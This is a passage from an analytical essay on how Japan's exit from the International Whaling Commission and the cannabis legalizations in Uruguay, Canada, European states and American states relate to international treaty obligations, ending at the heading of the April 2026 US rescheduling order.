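| Japan | 1,454 | 427 |
| Norway | 885 | 600 |
| Iceland | 350 | 160 |
| Total | 2,689 | 1,187 |

In return they would have stopped using objections, reservations and research permits, which would have closed every legal way round the ban. But agreeing to the draft meant admitting that some commercial whaling was acceptable. Australia and several Latin American governments refused, and the talks collapsed at the June 2010 meeting in Agadir. According to Komatsu, Norway and Iceland were also angry, because Japan had helped to bargain away their quotas.

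The three countries took about 825 whales in 2023, well below the proposed ceiling, so the deal's opponents have since done better on numbers than it would have guaranteed. But research whaling in the Antarctic went on until 2019, and nobody can know how the 2010 quotas would have shrunk over time. The agreement would also have kept Japan inside the IWC, at least for a while.

### The vote of September 2018 and the notice to leave

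Japan kept trying for a coastal quota. In 2014 it asked for 17 minke whales, a figure it had calculated by the IWC scientists' own method, and lost the vote. It then sent the governments that had voted against it a questionnaire about their reasons. By the Fisheries Agency's account, they gave no specific scientific or legal grounds and said only in general terms that they supported the moratorium. If the account is fair, those governments no longer considered the zero limit open to revision on better evidence. Many people would defend that view on ethical grounds, but it does not fit a moratorium that members had adopted as a pause for scientific review.

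In September 2018, at the IWC's meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil, Japan proposed a reform of the whole organization. A new Sustainable Whaling Committee would recommend catch limits, so that governments with opposite views of whaling could coexist. The members rejected the plan by 41 votes to 27, with two abstentions. At the same meeting, they had approved new quotas for Indigenous hunters and a procedure for renewing them automatically. Japan's delegation replied that if the IWC had no room for differing positions, Japan would have to reconsider its membership and examine every option.

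Japan then gave notice of its withdrawal on 26 December 2018. The convention allows a member to leave on 30 June if it gives notice by 1 January of that year. Japan withdrew on 30 June 2019, and whaling ships left port the next day. The Japan Times called the decision an extremely rare case of postwar Japan leaving a major international organization.

In its official statement, the government blamed its withdrawal on the missing review and the vote in Brazil. These grievances were real, but Japan had tolerated most of them for decades, and it had research programmes planned until 2027 and 2028. Kolmaš therefore argues that frustration with the IWC cannot explain the decision by itself, and that only domestic politics can.

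His account centres on Shinzo Abe, prime minister from 2012 to 2020, who wanted Japan to act as a strong and sovereign country and presented whaling as part of its culture. Abe's constituency included Shimonoseki, the home port of the Antarctic fleet. Toshihiro Nikai, the secretary-general of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, represented the part of Wakayama prefecture that contains the whaling town of Taiji. Their allies included other party members from whaling districts, the institute that ran the research hunts and the industry's association. The party also had a parliamentary league for whaling. The industry employed only about a thousand people, but it had supporters near the top of the government, and the public mostly approved of the exit.

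Kolmaš also points to the IWC, where Japan had spent years trying to build a majority, partly through development aid to small states. By 2018 it was clear that Japan could not win. The two explanations are compatible, since defeat in Brazil removed the last practical argument for staying, and Abe's government, unlike earlier ones, was willing to leave. The terms of the exit also let the government give up the Antarctic hunt, the part of Japanese whaling that caused the most trouble abroad, while presenting the change at home as a return to commercial whaling, although no official said that this was the aim.

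### Fewer whales after the exit

Japan caught fewer whales after it left the IWC to hunt them freely. Komatsu's figure of an 84% drop overstates the decline because it compares a peak quota of 1,454 whales, which the fleet never came near catching, with a quota of 227 that covered only July to December 2019. Whalers took 256 in those six months, probably because the government released part of a reserve it had held back. The Fisheries Agency's tables of actual catches give a fairer picture.

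| Period | Legal basis | Waters | Whales caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2005 | Research permits | Antarctic and North Pacific | 1,238 |
| Fiscal 2014 | Research permits | North Pacific | 196 |
| Fiscal 2018 | Research permits | Antarctic and North Pacific | 637 |
| 2020 | Japanese law, outside the IWC | Japan's own waters | 307 |
| 2024 | Japanese law, outside the IWC | Japan's own waters | 321 |

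The catch fell by about half between the last full year of research whaling and the first full year after Japan's exit. Nearly all of the fall came from the end of the Antarctic hunt, which stopped largely for legal reasons. Japan had relied on Article VIII of the whaling convention to kill whales on the high seas, and it gave up that right by leaving. According to Komatsu, the government limited whaling to Japan's exclusive economic zone, the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast, because it feared lawsuits under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. That convention requires states to work through international organizations to conserve whales, which may be one reason Japan still attends IWC meetings as an observer.

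The size of whale populations had little to do with where Japan stopped hunting. The IWC estimated the Antarctic minke population at 515,000, based on surveys that ended in 2004. The minke population that Japan hunts in its own waters numbers about 21,000.

Since leaving the IWC, Japan has set its catch limits with the Revised Management Procedure, which the IWC's scientists completed in 1992 but its members never used. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs stresses that each limit is below 1% of the estimated stock. A country that only wanted to escape the rules could have chosen looser ones, although its hunt would then have been harder to defend abroad.

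### Quotas and ships in 2026

The hunt has widened slowly since 2019. At first Japan allowed the killing of minke, Bryde's and sei whales. In 2024 it added the fin whale, the second-largest animal on earth, and whalers took 30 that year. The International Union for Conservation of Nature classes the species as vulnerable. The Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Initial allocations of TAC for 2026* sets the total allowable catch at 412 whales: 145 minke, 153 Bryde's, 56 sei and 58 fin. The total for 2025 was almost the same. Before fixing the minke quota, the agency subtracts the whales that drown in fishing nets, an average of 22 a year.

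Two fleets share the quota. Five small vessels hunt near the coast and bring their catch to land stations. The other fleet, a factory ship called the Kangei Maru and three catcher boats, is allotted all the fin and sei whales and most of the Bryde's whales. The ship is 113 metres long, and its crew can cut up, pack and freeze the meat on board. Its owner, Kyodo Senpaku, sent it to the port of Hakata in August 2026 to encourage people in Fukuoka to eat more whale, according to Fukuoka Now's *Whaling Mother Ship Makes Hakata Port Debut* (2026).

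Japan's government still supports the whaling industry with public money, but it has said that Japan will not hunt in the southern hemisphere, including the Antarctic. The catch is therefore unlikely to grow much unless the Fisheries Agency raises its estimates of the stocks in home waters or the government abandons that promise.

### Where the moratorium stands

Hunters worldwide killed 6,718 whales in 1986 and 1,213 in 2023, according to Statista, which uses IWC data. Indigenous hunters, whom the moratorium does not cover, killed 369 of the whales in the 2023 total. Even Japan, Norway and Iceland, the three countries that kept hunting commercially, have cut their catches a great deal, so whaling has declined far more than the moratorium's exceptions alone would suggest. Still, they killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024, according to the Environmental Investigation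 Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024).

Neither side in the IWC can change the rules, which takes a three-quarters majority. At the end of 2024, Japan's Fisheries Agency counted 50 members against whaling and 38 in favour of what it calls sustainable use. The grouping is rough because it is based on past votes, but neither bloc is near three-quarters. Between 1990 and its departure, Japan proposed a coastal quota 21 times and was defeated each time. Opponents of whaling have tried since 2001 to create a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic but have not succeeded.

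The same thing happened at the IWC's meeting in Hobart, Tasmania, from 27 September to 2 October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda, supported by Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo, proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that opened a path towards renewed commercial hunting. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reports that Grenada, which was not a sponsor, withdrew the text on the last day. The sanctuary proposal also failed. When Japan left, the IWC had lost its strongest advocate of whaling and a vote that could have helped to lift the ban.

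Iceland may now give up whaling by choice. In 2024 an interim government gave the country's only remaining whaling company a five-year licence, but the company did not hunt that year or the next, and it still had unsold meat from 2023. A working group reviewed the whaling law in 2025, and the Government of Iceland's *Skýrsla starfshóps um lagaumgjörð hvalveiða* (2025) records 383 public comments on its report, many in favour of ending the hunt. By April 2026 the government had committed to a bill that autumn to ban commercial whaling (Hutchins, *Iceland stands on the brink of resuming fin whale hunt*, 2026).

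The company still hunted that summer, and by 9 September it had killed 80 fin whales out of a quota of 150, according to an animal welfare group cited in AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026). The government has delayed the bill and now plans to submit it in February 2027. It says it is giving particular attention to a permanent ban but has not promised one. Because the government has a majority in parliament, the outcome depends mostly on whether it keeps to the plan.

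An Icelandic ban would leave Norway and Japan as the only countries with commercial whaling. But Iceland's 2002 reservation to the moratorium would still stand, so a later parliament could repeal the law and reopen the hunt without the IWC's approval.

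## Legalizing while staying in the treaty: Uruguay, Canada and Europe

Japan left the whaling convention before its ships resumed commercial hunting. Uruguay and Canada openly breached the drug treaties by legalizing cannabis while they were still members, and neither first sought an exception as Bolivia had done. Germany and Luxembourg planned to go nearly as far but settled for much less, largely because of EU law.

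### What Uruguay and Canada legalized

President José Mujica proposed in June 2012 that Uruguay regulate cannabis nationwide, and parliament passed the law in December 2013. Adults who register can buy the drug in a pharmacy, grow it at home or join a club that grows it for its members. Buyers are limited to 40 grams a month. The state licenses the growers who supply pharmacies and bans advertising, edible products and sales to tourists.

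Pharmacy sales began only in July 2017, and some pharmacies soon dropped out because their banks threatened to close their accounts. By early 2018, according to Jelsma and colleagues, about 21,500 people had registered to buy cannabis and 8,100 to grow it at home, and there were nearly 80 cannabis clubs. Officials estimated that together they made up a fifth of the country's users. By 2024, 37% of users got their cannabis legally, according to a government figure cited in IDPC's *The UNGASS decade in review* (2026).

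Canada chose a more commercial system. Justin Trudeau's government introduced its legalization bill, C-45, in April 2017, and legal sales began in October 2018. The federal government licenses producers, and each province decides who may run the shops. Legal sellers had 24% of the market after a year and about 78% by 2022. Police charged 16,697 adults with cannabis offences in 2017 and 2,550 in 2020.

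Article 4(c) of the Single Convention limits drugs to medical and scientific purposes, which leaves little room for laws that let shops sell cannabis to any adult. The 1988 convention also requires countries to criminalize growing and selling drugs in violation of the Single Convention, and the 1971 convention covers THC, the main intoxicating substance in cannabis. Jelsma and colleagues want legalization to succeed, but they agree with the INCB that the treaties forbid it.

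### Uruguay's appeal to human rights

Uruguay has not admitted a breach. Its government says a legal market serves the treaty's stated aim, the health and welfare of mankind, better than prohibition did. The negotiators, however, agreed on a means as well as an aim. The preamble, which states the aim, can help interpret an unclear clause, but Article 4(c) is clear. If each government could replace the agreed means with its own, the treaty would commit its members to very little.

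The government also argues that its human rights duties outrank drug control wherever the two conflict. It presents the legal market as a matter of health and security, and therefore of rights. Uruguay had taken this position before legalization, and in 2008 it sponsored a resolution on human rights in the Commission on Narcotic Drugs. In 2010 the UN's special rapporteur on the right to health wrote that human rights obligations should prevail when they conflict with drug control.

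Even if that ranking is correct, Uruguay needs to identify a right that it cannot respect without licensing the sale of cannabis. Such a right is hard to find. Uruguay could have spared users from punishment by not prosecuting them, which the treaties allow. Courts in Mexico and South Africa have ruled that bans on personal use violate the rights to personal development and to privacy, but those rulings protect people who use cannabis and do not by themselves require a licensed supply. Uruguay's best reply is that only a legal supply can keep buyers away from violent dealers. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about policy that other governments can reasonably doubt.

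The human rights argument has gained support since 2013. The office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights recommended "responsible regulation" of drug markets in 2023, and the High Commissioner, Volker Türk, has repeated the advice several times despite protests from Vienna. But a recommendation does not release a state from a treaty. Jelsma and colleagues similarly conclude that human rights give a government a strong reason to break the drug treaties, but that doing so is still a breach.

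The defence worked politically. In testimony published by TNI, John Walsh of WOLA told Canadian senators in April 2018 that Uruguay had suffered no sanctions in the four years since its law passed. He attributed much of this to timing. Voters in Colorado and Washington had approved legal sales in 2012, and the Obama administration had decided to tolerate them, so the United States was in a poor position to punish other countries. Walsh also said Uruguay had not been more candid because it did not want to be the only country admitting a breach and preferred to wait until others had the same problem.

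### Canada's admission

Canada had the same problem by 2018 and was more open about it. On 1 May the foreign minister, Chrystia Freeland, told the Standing Senate Committee on Foreign Affairs and International Trade (2018) that Bill C-45 would put Canada in contravention of all three UN drug conventions. She said that Canada still shared the conventions' overarching goal and would not advocate legalization for other countries.

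Her officials had tried to make the breach sound smaller. Mark Gwozdecky, an assistant deputy minister in her department, told the same Standing Senate Committee on Foreign Affairs and International Trade on 21 March that Canada would be in a "technical state of contravention". He pointed out that one of the conventions covers at least 124 substances, of which cannabis products are a small part. Eight days later Bruno Gélinas-Faucher, a doctoral candidate in international law at Cambridge, read the committee part of an internal note, obtained through an access to information request, in which officials had warned an earlier foreign minister of "a significant impact" on Canada's obligations. Dwight Newman, a law professor at the University of Saskatchewan, said that the bill would break dozens of specific commitments.

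Their evidence makes the word "technical" hard to defend. Counting substances is also a poor measure, because far more people use cannabis than any other illicit drug.

The committee's chair, Raynell Andreychuk, worried about the example Canada would set. She said that Canada had long avoided attaching reservations to treaties because exceptions water them down, and that she had heard fragile states with links to the drug trade cite national circumstances too. Gwozdecky answered that governments had recognized the need for flexibility in 2016, at the UN General Assembly's special session on drugs. But under the document they adopted there, states were to act "in conformity with" the three conventions, so it gave Canada little help.

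Canada admitted the breach but did not follow the rest of the advice from Jelsma and colleagues, which was to end it by lawful means. Gwozdecky said that Canada did not intend to take any treaty action for the time being, and dissatisfied senators asked the government for a plan to deal with the political and legal fallout, as Schmitz (2018) reported in *Senators push for plan to deal with fallout when Canada legalizes cannabis*. Eight years later, Canada is still in the Single Convention without any exception for cannabis.

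### Why Canada did not copy Bolivia

Freeland called withdrawal an "excessive response". The conventions regulate more than a hundred drugs, including opioids that were then causing a health crisis in Canada, and they secure the supply of medicines. This is a good argument against leaving permanently, but a weaker one against Bolivia's method of leaving and rejoining, which kept it outside the treaty for only thirteen months.

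Canada faced a greater obstacle because it had been one of the fifteen states that objected to Bolivia's reservation. Gélinas-Faucher thought that this made the same manoeuvre politically difficult. Martin Jelsma, testifying alongside Walsh, urged Canada to withdraw its objection because it would need a similar exemption itself. The legal case would also have been harder to make. Newman contrasted a reservation for all cannabis with Canada's small one for the use of peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, by some Indigenous communities. He argued that other states could call a reservation on such a widely used drug incompatible with the treaties' purpose, but he still considered trying for one more honourable than simply violating the treaties.

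Timing also counted against leaving and rejoining, which took Bolivia more than nineteen months. Had Canada given notice when it introduced its bill in April 2017, it would have left the Single Convention in January 2018 and, after a year for objections, rejoined in early 2019 at the earliest. Legal sales began in October 2018, so Canada would have had to delay them, as Newman was willing to do, or open its shops as a non-member, without the treaty's guarantee of help from foreign police and courts. It would probably also have needed exceptions to the other two conventions, whereas Bolivia had protected coca under the 1988 treaty from the start.

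Canada also faced little pressure to take any of these risks. In April 2017, a week after the government introduced its bill, other states re-elected Canada to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs in a contested vote. Canada received the second-highest number of votes, which Freeland cited as proof that its partners still valued it.

### The vote of December 2020

Gélinas-Faucher preferred changing the schedules, which does not require amending the treaty. A Canadian Senate committee had recommended reclassifying cannabis as early as 2002. The evidence behind the drug's status was old. Its last formal review was in 1935, and the WHO's expert committee began a new one in 2018.

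In 2019 the WHO recommended removing cannabis and its resin from Schedule IV, the strictest list. The Commission agreed on 2 December 2020 by 27 votes to 25, with Ukraine abstaining. Canada, Uruguay and the United States voted in favour, and Russia, China and Japan voted against. If one supporter had voted against, the proposal would have failed on a tie.

This is the only formal loosening of the treaty's rules on cannabis, and it was small. Cannabis stayed in Schedule I, so Article 4(c) still applies to it, and the laws of Uruguay and Canada still breach the treaty. The change removed the treaty's suggestion that governments consider banning cannabis even as a medicine, which many had already stopped doing. At the same meeting, members voted down other WHO proposals, including one to clarify the status of products containing cannabidiol, a non-intoxicating substance in cannabis.

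The vote also gives some idea of how a Canadian reservation would have fared. Nearly half of the Commission's members opposed even this modest step, and a third of the treaty's parties can block a reservation by objecting to it. Some governments that vote against a proposal in Vienna would not file a written objection, so the reservation might have survived, but the risk of its being blocked was much higher than it had been for coca.

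### Europe's smaller schemes

Four EU countries have legalized cannabis without legalizing a commercial market. IDPC calls their schemes "regulation-light".

| Country | Law passed | Home growing | Growers' clubs | Shops or pharmacies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay | 2013 | Yes | Yes | Pharmacies |
| Canada | 2018 | In most provinces | No | Licensed shops |
| Malta | 2021 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Luxembourg | 2023 | Yes | No | No |
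| Germany | 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Czechia | 2025 | Yes | No | No |

Luxembourg wanted a government-controlled supply chain, and Germany first planned licensed shops and then regional trials of commercial sales. Both governments gave up or slowed these plans. The main legal obstacle was a 2004 EU decision that requires member states to punish growing, producing and supplying internationally controlled drugs "when committed without right".

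Supporters of legalization can argue that a state licence supplies the "right". But according to IDPC, the European Commission prefers a strict reading and would consider proceedings against a member state that set up a supply market. The EU's Court of Justice can hear such cases and impose fines. The UN rule constrained Germany more than Canada because the EU had put a version of it into law that a court can enforce.

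Home growing was legally safer. The EU decision does not cover acts that people commit only for their own consumption. The 1988 convention requires states to criminalize possession and growing for personal use, but subject to each state's constitution and the basic concepts of its legal system. When Germany ratified the treaty, it declared that those concepts might change. This defence is reasonable for a person growing a few plants at home, although it is in tension with Article 4(c) of the 1961 convention, which also covers possession and use. Clubs have a weaker case because they grow cannabis for other people, even if Malta and Germany treat this as a shared form of growing for oneself.

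An early evaluation found that German clubs met less than 0.1% of the country's demand in 2024. Clubs could apply for permission only from July of that year, so the figure should rise, but most users still had to grow their own cannabis or buy it illegally. The law still changed a great deal for those users, as consumption-related cannabis offences fell by 64.6% between 2023 and 2024. The treaty limits blocked commercial supply but did little to protect the ban on use.

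A country could also defend a legal market as an experiment under the treaty's exception for "scientific purposes". Swiss cities rely on this exception for trials in which registered adults buy cannabis and researchers follow their health. A trial with a fixed end, enrolled participants and published results fits the wording of Article 4(c) reasonably well, but studying a permanent national market does not make it research.

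A court might test the claim as the judges tested Japan's research whaling, by asking whether a program's design suits its stated aims, and few commercial markets would pass. The INCB does not seem to accept the claim readily either, since it warned the Netherlands and Germany, among others, in its 2023 and 2024 reports about plans to explore or pilot legal regulation.

### An agreement among the legalizers

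Jelsma and colleagues proposed in 2018 that countries with legal markets change the treaty among themselves only, through inter se modification under Article 41 of the Vienna Convention. These countries would promise the other parties to stop their cannabis from leaking into places that still ban it. They could report their non-medical cannabis to the INCB separately, as the board has invited Bolivia to do for its reserved uses of coca. Unlike Bolivia's reservation, the agreement would allow trade, so small farmers in traditional cannabis-growing countries could sell to the new legal markets.

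The history of Article 41 partly supports them. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted it, discussed the procedure at length in 1964. Some members thought it was needed because one party's refusal could otherwise block any change to a treaty and drive others to leave it, as later happened with Bolivia. It was suggested before the Canadian Senate that the procedure was only for groups that want stricter rules. Jelsma and colleagues answer that the drafters would then have had no reason to include protections for the other parties and the treaty's purpose.

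The proposal could fail on either of those two protections. Jelsma told the senators that whether an agreement would affect other parties' rights depends on the kind of treaty. Two members of a disarmament treaty cannot exempt themselves, because each state disarms on condition that the others do. He thinks drug control is different, and that a change can stay confined to the states that make it. His evidence is that many countries now have legal medical cannabis, and countries that ban it strictly have suffered no major effects. Newman had told the committee three weeks earlier that such an agreement would undermine other members' rights, because the drug treaties oblige members to give one another legal assistance. He said that Bill C-45 significantly reduced that assistance, but that a group of legalizing countries could agree to keep providing it, as he wanted Canada to do by amending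 its bill.

The condition protecting the treaty's purpose is harder to meet. Jelsma argued that prohibition cannot be an absolute principle because the treaties leave out alcohol and many other psychoactive substances, but governments can be strict about the drugs they list while leaving others alone.

The INCB went further and claimed that no such agreement could ever be valid. An official in its secretariat submitted a brief to the Canadian Senate, dated 13 April 2018, as a statement of the board's policy. According to TNI, the brief described the limit to medical and scientific purposes as a "peremptory norm", meaning a rule so fundamental that no state may depart from it, even by treaty. Recognized examples include the prohibitions of genocide, slavery and torture.

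TNI's rebuttal is convincing. A rule becomes peremptory only if the international community of states as a whole accepts it as such, and the International Law Commission has never found that states regard the drug limit this way. The Single Convention itself allows reservations and amendments, and Article 49 let some governments permit coca chewing and other non-medical uses for years. If the limit were peremptory, Bolivia's reservation would also be void, yet the board was asking Bolivia for statistics under it. An agreement on cannabis would still have to meet the ordinary conditions of Article 41 to be lawful.

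No group of states is known to have tried this. One likely reason is that a government that signs such an agreement concedes that its market would otherwise break the treaty. American officials have denied any breach, and Uruguay has avoided the question. Freeland told the senators that the idea was "worth thinking about", but that the government's priority was its policy at home. The main practical benefit would be trade, which has little appeal for a government that promised its neighbours to keep cannabis inside its borders. Canada still treats unauthorized export as a serious crime. Germany and Luxembourg would gain even less, because an agreement about the UN treaties would not change EU law.

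These countries have also suffered very little for breaking the treaty, so the only certain gain from the method would be a tidier legal position. As of 2026 the method remains a proposal.

### What the INCB could do

The INCB tried nearly every means of persuasion it had. It sent a mission to Canada in October 2016 and wrote in that year's report that the medical limit "gives no room for flexibility". It suggested that Canada could protect young people and decriminalize minor offences without legalizing cannabis. Its brief of April 2018 asked Canada to reconsider the bill and warned of "serious negative ramifications" for the drug control system, according to IDPC's *In bid to intimidate Canada on cannabis regulation, INCB is reckless* (2018). The next month the board also heard outside experts on cannabis. Bewley-Taylor welcomed this addition to its methods in *INCB Hearing on the Use of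 Cannabis for Medical and Non-Medical Purposes* (2018). Canada still passed Bill C-45 that June.

The board has never recommended an embargo against a country for legalizing cannabis. If other governments had followed such a recommendation against Canada, patients there might have lost imported medicines. The board is also responsible for helping patients get those medicines, so the threat of an embargo was never very credible.

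Other governments had a stronger remedy under Article 48 of the Single Convention, which allows them to take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Australia had won its whaling case against Japan in that court, but no government is known to have taken Uruguay or Canada there over cannabis legalization.

Meanwhile, the number of people living where adults may legally possess and use cannabis rose from 20 million in 2015 to over 380 million in 2026, according to an IDPC estimate that includes American states and South Africa.

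The board's report for 2025, published in March 2026, opens in a milder tone. It gives more space to synthetic drugs and to the shortage of morphine in poorer countries than to cannabis. The board then writes that members of the Commission disagree over "the conventions' applicability to the non-medical use of cannabis", a question it had treated as closed in 2016. In the opening paragraphs, the board asks governments for more political will to meet their obligations but names no offending country. It has not withdrawn its view that legal markets violate the treaties.

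## A ban undone from below: cannabis in the American states

Unlike Uruguay and Canada, the United States has never legalized cannabis nationally. Congress banned the drug in the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, and growing or selling it for recreation is still a federal crime in every state. Yet by December 2025 voters or legislators in 28 American jurisdictions had legalized non-medical use, according to UNODC's *Cannabis legalization and regulations*. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) counts 24 states and the District of Columbia. The other three are presumably the territories of Guam, the Northern Mariana Islands and the US Virgin Islands.

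### A federal ban without local police

Federal law outranks state law in the United States, so no state can make cannabis fully legal. The Supreme Court confirmed this in Gonzales v. Raich (2005), when it ruled that the federal ban applied to Californian patients whose cannabis was lawful under state law and had never left the state.

But the constitution does not let the federal government use the states as its agents. In Printz v. United States (1997), a case about background checks on gun buyers, the Court held that Congress cannot order local police to carry out a federal programme. In Murphy v. NCAA (2018), a case about sports betting, it held that Congress cannot forbid a state to repeal its own prohibition. A state may therefore repeal its cannabis ban and assign its police to other work. The federal ban remains, but only federal agents are left to enforce it.

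State and local police made nearly all of the roughly 750,000 cannabis arrests that the FBI counted in 2012. The federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) arrested about 30,000 people that year for offences involving drugs of every kind. Federal prosecutors could close any shop they chose, but the federal government had too few agents to police millions of customers.

The federal government could have sued the states, but James Cole, then the deputy attorney general, told a Senate committee in September 2013 that a judge might strike down a state's licensing rules for conflicting with federal law but could not make the state restore its criminal penalties. A successful lawsuit would have left people free to possess cannabis under state law and removed the rules on who could sell it. In 2014 Nebraska and Oklahoma asked the Supreme Court to strike down Colorado's licensing system, complaining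 that its cannabis was crossing their borders. The Court declined to hear the case in 2016.

### From medical use to open sale

California's voters approved medical cannabis in November 1996. Federal law treated the drug as having no medical use, so doctors could not prescribe it, and the new law relied on their recommendations instead. The Clinton administration threatened to take away the prescribing rights of doctors who recommended the drug. Federal courts stopped this on free speech grounds, and recommendations, or "certifications", became the basis of the medical cannabis systems that forty states now have.

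UNODC describes the legalization of recreational supply as the end of a continuum that often starts with medical use, which made the drug seem more normal. All 24 states that have legalized recreational use had medical laws first, which fits this sequence. But 16 of the 40 states with medical laws have not legalized recreational use, so one does not automatically lead to the other.

After Colorado and Washington voted for legal sales in 2012, the Obama administration took nine months to respond. On 29 August 2013 Deputy Attorney General James Cole sent federal prosecutors a memorandum that listed eight federal concerns, including sales to minors, profits for gangs and the movement of cannabis into states that still banned it. Prosecutors were normally to leave the matter to the state if it regulated its market strictly and enforced its own rules. The memorandum did not change federal law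 or give anyone immunity, but its conditions gave states a reason to regulate tightly.

Congress went further for medical cannabis. In every budget since fiscal year 2015 it has barred the Justice Department from spending money to prevent states from carrying out their medical laws. Courts have read this as a ban on prosecuting people who follow those laws, according to the Congressional Research Service, although it gives recreational sellers no protection. The restriction is also temporary, and a federal appeals court warned in 2016 that Congress could restore the money at any time and prosecutors could then charge people for what they had done in the meantime.

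The same budget law did the opposite in the District of Columbia, which Congress governs directly. Voters there had just legalized possession and home growing, and Congress barred the city from legalizing sales. In November 2026 a Senate committee proposed keeping that bar (Angell 2026, *Cannabis companies sue DEA over rescheduling requirements*). Congress did prevent a legal market where it had direct authority, even though many of the legislators involved came from states that had one.

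Jeff Sessions, the attorney general in Donald Trump's first administration, withdrew the Cole memorandum on 4 January 2018, three days after recreational shops opened in California. He told prosecutors to decide cannabis cases as they would any others. The withdrawal had little effect. Cory Gardner, a Republican senator from Colorado, held up Justice Department appointments until Trump assured him in April that the government would leave his state's industry alone. Vermont legalized possession later in January, and Michigan's voters approved a commercial market in November.

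The withdrawal removed a written assurance but left the other reasons for holding back in place. There were still few federal agents, jurors came from states that had voted for legalization, and senators of both parties had legal businesses in their states to defend. Later administrations have not made such prosecutions a priority either.

The unenforced ban still had effects. Under section 280E of the tax code, a business that traffics in the most strictly controlled drugs cannot deduct ordinary expenses such as rent and wages, even if its state has licensed it. Moving cannabis across a state line remained a federal crime, so each state had to grow its own supply. Many banks also refused to serve the industry.

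### Prosecutorial discretion and the treaty

The United States says it complies with the Single Convention because federal law still bans cannabis. This claim relies on prosecutorial discretion. The argument is that a prosecutor who leaves a Colorado shop alone is only choosing how to use limited resources, as prosecutors do everywhere. In October 2014 William Brownfield, the State Department's senior official on drugs, added a political argument. He said that the conventions allowed some flexibility, that governments should tolerate differences between their policies, and that he could hardly condemn other countries for experiments that two American states were making. Three years earlier, his government had led the opposition to Bolivia's amendment on coca chewing.

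The INCB replied that the duty covers a country's whole territory, which is standard treaty law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains that rule and also says that a country cannot use its internal law to justify breaking a treaty. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary international law.

The drug treaties give the American argument some support. The 1988 convention recognizes prosecutors' discretion and requires governments only to "endeavour" to use it to make enforcement as effective as possible. No drug treaty sets a minimum number of prosecutions. This is a fair defence of police who ignore people smoking cannabis at home.

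Federal prosecutors' discretion is a poor defence of a licensed industry, because it can explain why Washington did not intervene but not why a state issued licences. Article 4 of the Single Convention requires "legislative and administrative measures", so a statute that nobody applies meets only part of the duty. International law also attributes the acts of a province or state to the country it belongs to. When Colorado inspects a grower, issues a licence and collects the tax, those count as acts of the United States toward other treaty members.

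### The order of April 2026

Federal law began to change in December 2025, when Trump told his attorney general to finish reclassifying cannabis. The Controlled Substances Act has five schedules, which do not match the treaty's four. In 1970 Congress put cannabis in federal Schedule I, which is for drugs with no accepted medical use. Schedule III holds medicines such as ketamine and Tylenol with codeine. Moving a drug between schedules normally requires a scientific review and a formal hearing. A May 2024 proposal to move cannabis to Schedule III had stalled at the hearing stage.

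On 22 April 2026 the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, signed an order that avoided this process for part of the market. It immediately placed any cannabis-based drug approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and any cannabis covered by a state medical licence, in Schedule III. The Justice Department (2026) announced the order the next day and justified it by citing the states' long record of regulation, built up in defiance of federal law, and "the need for a common-sense approach to this reality".

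Blanche's legal basis was the Single Convention. Under section 811(d)(1) of the American drug law, if a treaty requires the government to control a drug, the attorney general puts it in the schedule he "deems most appropriate" for carrying out the treaty, without the usual findings or hearing. In the full order, which opponents attached to New Directions Addiction Recovery Services' *Petition for Review of Final Agency Action* (2026), Blanche reasoned that section 811(d)(1) applies because the Single Convention requires the United States to control cannabis. Justice Department lawyers had concluded in 2024 that Schedule III would satisfy most of the treaty's demands, and new regulations could meet the rest. He reasoned that this left several lawful schedules to choose from, and the health department had recommended Schedule III in August 2023.

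The new regulations exist mainly because of the treaty. Imports and exports still need individual permits, which Schedule III drugs often do not, and state-licensed growers are subject to production quotas. Article 23, which requires a government agency to buy the whole cannabis harvest, was the hardest duty to fit. Under the order, each grower sets a nominal price, and the DEA buys the crop at that price and sells it back with an administrative fee added. Until the sale is complete, the grower must keep the crop in storage that the agency can inspect. This reduces the state-run trade described in the treaty to two accounting entries, though the inspections may still help prevent diversion.

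The order deals less well with prescriptions. It lists requiring medical prescriptions for patients among the American duties under the treaty, and for FDA-approved products it requires a prescription that gives the drug's strength, quantity and directions for use. For state-licensed cannabis, it accepts the certification that state law already uses, if it is signed and dated and identifies the patient and the practitioner. A patient can meet that requirement without a doctor choosing a product or dose.

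According to a footnote, the DEA complies with the treaty's limit to medical and scientific purposes by confining the change to approved drugs and medical licences. The Justice Department thus accepted in writing that this limit governs what American law may permit. On that reading, the only defence for the recreational markets in 24 states is that federal prosecutors leave them alone.

### What the order leaves illegal

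| Product | Federal schedule | Position since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA-approved drugs made from the cannabis plant | III | Legal on prescription |
| Cannabis under a state medical licence | III | Legal under drug law if the business registers with the DEA |
| Recreational cannabis, including from licensed shops | I | Federal crime to grow, sell or possess |
| Synthetic THC, apart from medicines already reclassified | I | Federal crime outside authorized research |
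| Hemp, which contains very little THC | None | Legal, but under a narrower definition from 12 November 2026 |

A medical business gets no benefit under federal drug law until it applies to register with the DEA. The agency must accept a state licence as conclusive proof that the applicant complies with state law, and a business that applied within sixty days could keep trading while it waited. If the state licence lapses, the federal registration ends too. The order also frees medical licensees from section 280E, so they can deduct their expenses like other companies. The Treasury has said it plans to offer relief for past years.

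Whether this legalizes medical cannabis depends on the federal law in question. Jacob Sullum wrote in the libertarian magazine Reason that it does not, because the FDA would first have to approve specific products. The Congressional Research Service thinks some businesses can now comply with the Controlled Substances Act, but not necessarily with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which forbids sending unapproved medicines across state lines.

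Recreational sellers gained nothing. Even if all cannabis moved to Schedule III, selling it for recreation would still be a federal crime, as selling ketamine for recreation is. The mandatory minimum sentences for large quantities would also stay, because Congress tied them to cannabis by name. Sellers would mainly gain the tax deductions, a large benefit for businesses that already operate with little fear of prosecution.

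### The hearing and the lawsuits

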